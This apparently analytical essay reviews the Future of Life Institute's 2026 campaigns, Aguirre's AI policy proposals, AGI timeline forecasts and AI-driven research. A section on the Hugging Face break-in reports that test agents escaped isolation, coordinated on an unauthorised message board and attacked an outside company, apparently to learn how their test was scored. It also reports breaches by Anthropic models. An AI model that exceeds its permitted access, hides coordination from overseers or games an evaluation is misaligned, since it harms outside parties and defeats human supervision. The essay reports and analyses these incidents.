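The statement covered what to prohibit but included little about what companies should build instead. In March 2026, a coalition of conservative, progressive and civil society groups announced the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which addresses that question. Its principles come under five headings: keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentration of power, protecting the human experience, human agency and liberty, and the responsibility of AI companies. One principle opposes a superintelligence race. The signatories agree only with "the spirit" of the principles, so they can disagree about particular ones.

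Aguirre's *A Better Path for AI* followed in May. According to the announcement that Donline reposted, it addresses questions the declaration left open, such as what "meaningful human control" requires technically and how the law should assign liability. The institute released a long interview about it a day earlier, on 11 May, *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements (with Anthony Aguirre)* (2026).

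Aguirre divides the problem into four races, which the Future of Life Institute lists in its notes to the interview. Companies compete for people's **attention**, as social media firms already do by designing feeds that are hard to put down, and for their **attachment**, the emotional bond a user may form with a chatbot. In the race for **automation**, they try to replace workers, and in the race for **superintelligence**, they seek power over everyone else. Aguirre argues that all four can concentrate power and weaken people's control over their own lives.

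The first two races give the argument a more familiar starting point. A parent whose teenager spends every evening talking to an AI companion doesn't need to believe in an intelligence explosion to think that something is wrong. The link to superintelligence is looser. The same companies and commercial pressure may be behind both, but a company could make an addictive chatbot without getting close to superintelligence, so evidence that the first race is harmful doesn't help much in judging how likely the last one is to end in disaster.

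Most of the remedies come from *Keep the Future Human*.

| | *Keep the Future Human* (2025) | *A Better Path for AI*, as announced (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Strict, for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence | Tied to autonomy, so that controllable tools have an advantage in the market |
| Safety rules | Five tiers, from no requirements to prohibition | Tiers of oversight that rise with capability and risk |
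| Compute | Caps of 10^27 FLOP and 10^20 FLOP/s | Controls that close the path to superintelligence and leave other AI development "wide open" |
| Alternative | Tool AI | Tool AI, described as economically competitive |

The interview also covers limits on who may have access to AI systems, guardrails outside the AI system itself, and international cooperation.

The liability rule is meant to make replacement less profitable, and a small example shows how. Suppose a company can save $1 million a year with an AI tool that its staff control, or $1.4 million with an autonomous agent that has a 1% yearly chance of causing $60 million in damage. If victims can prove fault in only one case out of ten, the agent's expected liability is $60,000 and the company will choose the agent. If the company must pay whether or not it was at fault, as in the 2025 essay, the expected liability is $600,000 and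 the tool is the better choice. (The figures are invented, and they assume that the tool causes no damage.)

The rule would do much less about unemployment. A worker who loses a job to a safe and reliable agent has usually suffered no injury that a court would recognise, so the agent's owner would pay nothing. Compute limits would similarly do little about companion chatbots, which need far less compute than systems near the caps. Of the four races, the race for automation seems to have the weakest remedy.

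The emphasis has changed more than the remedies. The subtitle of Aguirre's 2025 essay called for closing "the gates" to both AGI and superintelligence and mentioned the alternative last. The 2026 announcement begins with people staying in control and sharing the benefits of AI, and it puts liability ahead of compute. It omits the numerical caps and the term AGI, and it proposes completely closing off only the path to superintelligence. These changes make the plan easier to explain and support, but they also give regulators less detail, since "compute governance" could mean anything from a reporting form to a shutdown order. The Future of Life Institute's June 2026 newsletter, *Pope Leo XIV on AI*, says the framework incorporates the principles of the earlier essay, so the institute has probably changed its presentation rather than its position.

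### The campaigns of 2026

The institute makes the same case in simpler terms in its advertising. In February 2026 it launched Protect What's Human, a multimillion-dollar campaign with advertisements across the United States, to push for state and federal safety rules. The institute tells visitors to its website that big technology companies are racing to build uncontrollable systems "designed to replace humans", a claim they can understand without knowing what superintelligence is.

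The institute also moved into subjects that its early explainers had ignored. In March, Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida directed state agencies to work with it on a training course for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps. The institute later announced more than $1.5 million for 16 religious projects on the race to AGI, and in the autumn it brought over 650 people to Washington for a Pro-Human Assembly. The newsletter about the assembly was titled "What do Bernie and Bannon agree on?" (Bernie is the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders).

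This work answers part of the criticism that Timnit Gebru and her co-authors made in 2023, because a reporting form for chatbot harm deals with people who are being hurt now. It also carries a risk for the institute, because someone who joins a campaign to protect children from chatbots may be satisfied once lawmakers pass a child safety law, and may have no interest in limits on compute.

In July the institute published a new edition of its AI Safety Index, in which outside experts grade nine companies. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute also reported that the largest companies had weakened important safety commitments while their models became more powerful. It had predicted on its position page two years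 earlier that competition would push companies to break voluntary promises, and it now had examples. Because the institute campaigns for regulation, it has an interest in finding that self-regulation fails, so the specific commitments that companies dropped are stronger evidence than the grades.

### When the companies talked about slowing down

By the summer of 2026, AI companies were also raising the possibility of a pause. In early June, Anthropic said that a worldwide slowdown in frontier development would "likely be a good thing", according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026). Anthropic wanted the world to have the option to slow down, but warned that if one company stopped alone, its rivals would race ahead. The institute responded within days with its *Statement* (2026) on Anthropic's warning about AI that improves itself. In its next newsletter,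 *What does global governance of AI look like?*, the institute told subscribers that both Anthropic and OpenAI had suggested a pause might be needed.

Anthropic's position is close to the "central hope" of the 2023 FAQ, that companies might stop together when none would stop alone. It is still much weaker than the prohibition in the superintelligence statement, which would apply whether or not companies wanted it. A company that wants the option of a pause can keep training larger models until others agree to stop.

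The institute's August newsletter, *The most urgent warning shot yet*, reported that an OpenAI model had broken out of containment and hacked another company. This real accident was a better example than any the institute had invented. The newsletter also reported that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked for the tools to slow development down. The institute had probably avoided asking for a slowdown in 2015 because it wanted to keep the goodwill of people like them.

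The institute's demands became more specific in September. After heads of state jointly called for control of frontier AI, its director of policy, Mark Brakel, said on 28 September that people must press companies to "immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement", meaning the use of AI to build better AI. The Asilomar principles had asked only for strict safety measures around this practice.

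This demand deals with a weakness in Aguirre's compute caps, which do little to slow the discovery of better algorithms. If AI systems make most of those discoveries, limiting their role in research would keep the caps useful for longer. But it is hard to decide where the limit should be. An AI agent that designs and trains its own successor is clearly over it, while an engineer who asks a chatbot to find a bug in the training code probably isn't. Most of the work inside an AI company falls between the two, and judging how much of an idea came from a machine is far harder for an inspector than counting chips.

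## How the explainers' factual claims compare with the evidence of 2026

The explainers contain few predictions with dates, but several of their claims about experts and machines were specific enough to check by late 2026.

| Claim | Where it appears | Evidence now | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers at a 2015 conference gave human-level AI even odds by 2045 | Myths list | Later forecasts range from 2028 to 2098, depending mostly on the definition | Still plausible, but too early to judge |
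| Most people who worry about superhuman AI think it is at least decades away | Myths list | Some worried researchers at AI companies now speak of ten years or less | Out of date |
| The vast majority of experts no longer find it tenable that AGI is decades away | *Keep the Future Human* | Large surveys give median dates of 2042 and 2050 | Wrong about experts in general, but close for company staff |
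| AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within two to five years | *Keep the Future Human* | Forecasters expect a weak version in 2028 and a fuller one in 2032 | Too early to judge |
| Machines can pursue goals | Myths list | AI agents broke into a company, apparently to learn how a test was scored | Correct |
| A dangerous AI needs only an internet connection | Myths list | The same agents had no bodies | Correct for hacking, untested for anything larger |
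| Existing or known techniques will probably take AI past human level | *Keep the Future Human* | Rapid progress, but many researchers expect to need a breakthrough | Partly supported |
| Recursive self-improvement is "not yet possible" | *Keep the Future Human* | AI does much more AI research than in 2025, under human supervision | Still correct |

### Forecasts of human-level AI

The 2045 answer from Puerto Rico was typical of a group with a special interest in advanced AI. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025), a paper on a survey from 2012 and 2013, reports a median between 2040 and 2050. AI researchers in general expected a later date. Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the median dates as 2061 in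 the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round. The median has moved from 16 years after the Puerto Rico date to three years before it.

AI Impacts published the latest round of its survey in September 2026 but asked the questions in December 2024, so the 2042 forecast was already 21 months old when it appeared. Only 10% of the people invited replied, leaving 1,580 usable responses. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less than they used to.

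Three other sources are useful for comparison. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers given in April and May 2026 by a regular panel, including AI experts and "superforecasters", people with very good forecasting records. Metaculus, the forecasting website that Aguirre helped create, had at least about 1,800 forecasters on each of its two main AGI questions in July. The blogger Scott Alexander gives his own estimate in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*.

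| Forecast | What has to happen | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI | 2028 |
| Metaculus | The first general AI system | 2032 |
| Scott Alexander | AI is intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
| AI researchers | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| Superforecasters | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
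| AI experts | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI researchers | Machines can fully automate every occupation | 2098 |

Much of the difference comes from the definitions. The panel's definition requires AGI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A single occupation that is hard to automate could delay that date by years. Alexander's definition leaves out the most difficult tenth of jobs, so the same technology could meet it much earlier. AI Impacts also uses a demanding definition, which covers physical tasks, but its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) told respondents to think about "feasibility, not adoption".

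The panel's 2050 also depends on a condition. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and 2050 is the even-odds date only if that happens. The overall probability by 2050 is therefore roughly

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

For the overall probability to reach 50%, the conditional probability must be 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. The experts gave conditional probabilities of 50% for 2050 and 75% for 2065. Since 62.5% is halfway between these, their overall probability would reach 50% in about 2057. This date is approximate because it combines medians from separate answers, but quoting 2050 as the date when experts expect AGI makes them sound more confident than they were.

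The panellists were also predicting each other's opinions. Someone who expects AGI in 2040, followed by five years of argument about whether it counts, should answer 2045. Comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel, describe how an earlier question of this kind led to an error that the organisers corrected in their report.

Wording can matter even more than definitions. A job is a collection of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job. Yet the researchers' dates for these two milestones are 56 years apart, and according to Portfolio, AI Impacts doesn't know why. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AGI forecasts, warns about this framing effect and about surveys that attract people who are optimistic about AI. None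 of these medians should be treated as accurate to within ten years.

Some evidence suggests that the panel underestimates the pace of progress. The panel also forecast results from METR, a non-profit that measures the length of software tasks AI can complete by the hours a human expert would need. When the survey began, the best AI could complete 1.5-hour tasks 80% of the time. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. This is a good reason to move one's own estimate earlier, though software tasks are easier to practise and check than most professional work.

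### Whether "decades away" is still tenable

Aguirre wrote in March 2025 that the idea of AGI being decades away was "simply no longer tenable to the vast majority of experts", but many experts evidently still found it tenable. AI Impacts had finished surveying researchers about three months earlier, and their median date was 18 years away, though for a more demanding milestone than AGI because it included physical work. A year later, the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an even later date for non-physical work alone.

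Aguirre also wrote that expert estimates had fallen over ten years from decades or centuries to "single-digit years". He was right that they had fallen, but the median wait in the AI Impacts surveys went from 45 years to 18, which is still in double digits.

His claim fits people who work at AI companies much better. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. Over half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. Their opinion is valuable because they can see models before the public does, but they also chose to work at a company that expects rapid progress, and many probably own shares in it. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel was far more cautious. In *The Longitudinal Expert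 AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

Aguirre's case is also stronger under a looser definition of AGI. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian report on the survey, says 22.3% thought such a system already existed and another 43.7% expected one within five years. The sample is small, but the result shows how easily a survey using a looser definition can produce a majority for early AGI.

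Aguirre took his numerical forecast from Metaculus, citing a 25% chance of AGI within one to two years and a 50% chance within two to five. The second range runs from March 2027 to March 2030. By July 2026, the Metaculus date for weakly general AI was August 2028, which is inside that range, and the date for the first general system was October 2032, more than two years after it ends. Neither date has arrived, so the forecast hasn't failed, but it now looks too early for full AGI.

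He was also writing at a time of unusual confidence. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks forecasters who publish their dates and revise them. In 2023 and 2024 they generally moved their dates earlier, but in 2025 only one did. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier again. FutureSearch, which made the chart, compares forecasts of when AI could do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people, and admits that this definition only loosely fits what some of the forecasters were predicting.

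Later in the year, the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts are among the best known, reported only slightly shorter timelines in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Its model began with a narrower milestone than AGI, an "Automated Coder" so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A company could reach that point years before AI could replace its lawyers or managers.

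### The "few years away" myth

The Future of Life Institute's list of myths includes the belief that people worried about AI expect it within a few years. Correcting that belief was fair in 2016, but by 2026 some of the most worried people did expect AI soon, and several of them worked at the companies building it. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects examples. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, put it at about 50% but gave no date.

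A few alarming quotations don't show what most worried people think. In the AI Impacts survey, 51% of researchers put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power at 10% or more. The median forecast for machines that can do every task was 2042, so many of these researchers probably still expected such machines to be more than ten years away. The correction is therefore out of date mainly in presenting short timelines as a misunderstanding, since some well-informed people now expect them.

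### The Hugging Face break-in

In an attack lasting from 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI described the attack in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and METR published an independent investigation on 26 August.

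METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

This is much better evidence that machines can have goals than the heat-seeking missile in the myths list, because these agents jointly attacked a target outside their test.

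In a note, Aguirre makes a stronger claim. He calls the idea that AI can't have its own goals "absolute nonsense" and says an AI system can develop goals that nobody gave it and that only it knows about. The incident supports part of this. OpenAI hadn't asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, but the attack was probably a means to a goal it had assigned, since learning how the scoring worked would have helped them do well in its test. The agents' goals also didn't stay secret for long, because METR could study their messages afterwards.

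The incident also confirms that software can harm an outside company without a robot body. Anthropic disclosed similar accidents on 30 July, when it said its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

None of this shows what a superintelligence would do. Skilled human hackers have been breaking into companies for decades, so the attack is no evidence of the superhuman abilities described in the myths list. The agents were also taking a hacking test, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how they would act on an ordinary task, such as booking a holiday. And OpenAI contained them once it knew what they were doing.

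Supervision is the greater worry. Companies test AI systems before release to catch dangerous behaviour, but here the test itself caused the harm. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to identify its own agents, and a more capable system could do much more in that time.

### The abilities AI still lacked

Aguirre, in *At the threshold*, a chapter of his essay, lists 15 abilities in which AI was still below human experts. For each one he estimates how likely it is that AI will reach human level through (1) more of the same training, (2) the addition of techniques that researchers already know, or (3) new techniques. These are five of the rows:

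| Ability | More of the same | Known techniques | New techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| Planning | 10% | 85% | 5% |
| Flexible problem-solving | 15% | 75% | 10% |
| Learning and memory | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| Models of the world | 20% | 50% | 30% |

The figures for reasoning add up to 105%, both in the original PDF and on the essay's website. The other 14 rows each add up to 100%. Aguirre explains in a note that he built the table around AI systems of mid-2024 and later revised the row for reasoning, which he regarded as "essentially solved". He probably raised one number and forgot to lower another. The mistake doesn't affect his argument.

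A bigger problem is his conclusion that the table makes it "fairly clear" that AI is on track to pass human intelligence with existing or known techniques. Each row supports him except the one on sentience, which he doesn't think AI needs. But a system that is better than people in every other respect needs all the other abilities at once. If the 14 forecasts were independent, the chance that none of these abilities requires a new technique would be the product of the 14 chances, or about 15%. He says progress in one ability usually comes with progress in others, so the true figure should be higher. It can't be above 70%, his figure for models of the world, because that is the lowest of the 14. His own numbers therefore put the chance that a new technique is needed between 30% and about 85%.

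He allows for surprises, and AI may be dangerous without every item on the list. Still, researchers are less confident than his conclusion suggests. In the Cybernews survey, 52.4% thought AGI required a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods were enough, and 26.2% thought they might be.

The table has no dates, so its timing can't be checked, but some of the abilities in it, including planning, have clearly improved. Aguirre points out that a system must get each step right 97% of the time to have an even chance of completing a 20-step task. To succeed 80% of the time, it must get each step right almost 99% of the time. An AI system that completes three-hour software tasks 80% of the time must therefore either make very few mistakes or be good at correcting them.

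The best test of flexible problem-solving is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve without training. The top score was about 0.5% when the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that in September the model scored 62.7% with the standard software around it and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing context. The model was the same in both tests, so the difference came from the software. Aguirre would count such software as a known technique, and he had expected known techniques to matter most for this kind of problem-solving. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the jump to 62.7% came from larger scale and how much from new methods.

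Learning and memory remain harder to judge. In 2025 large general-purpose models could learn within a conversation or during further training, but companies had not built continual learning into them. Astral Codex Ten lists this among the reasons AGI might arrive late, since improvised notes may be a poor substitute for continual learning. If so, AI could excel at three-hour tasks and still do worse than a new employee would after both had spent six months in the job.

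### AI that improves AI

Aguirre describes AI's improvement as a feedback cycle. He writes that it has five stages, but his table has six:

- **Infrastructure:** success attracts investment, which pays for better hardware over several years.
- **Model development:** people lead the research and AI assists them, over one to two years.
- **Data generation:** AI produces training data, over months.
- **Tool development:** AI builds its own supporting software, over days or weeks.
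- **Network self-improvement:** groups of AI systems find better ways to work together, over hours to weeks.
- **Recursive improvement:** AGI or superintelligence improves itself without people.

He marks the last stage "not yet possible", which was almost true by definition because he reserved it for systems that are already AGI. He also writes in his summary that a runaway in AI capability has "arguably" begun. Both statements can be true only if the runaway can start while people still lead the research, so the second stage is the most important one to track.

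Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading, which is a reason to treat the exact figure with caution. OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had built an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the research priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) adds that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human help.

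There is less independent evidence, and it shows weaker results. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to show what AI research agents generally achieve, but they fit the companies' own accounts, in which AI does well at defined tasks and people still decide what is worth doing.

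People disagree about the last stage partly because they define recursive self-improvement differently. In the Cybernews survey, 26.2% of researchers thought it already existed. Playtech describes it as a system that helps create a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with little human involvement. This is a much looser definition than Aguirre's. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) still treat an intelligence explosion as a possibility in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The paper's 22 authors include senior people from OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as Hinton and Bengio.

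A runaway should also speed up AI's overall progress. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the rise was about 16 points a year, slightly above that trend. So far the index shows steady progress and no runaway, though AI's growing share of the research may take time to affect the index, and it may only be making up for problems that are getting harder.
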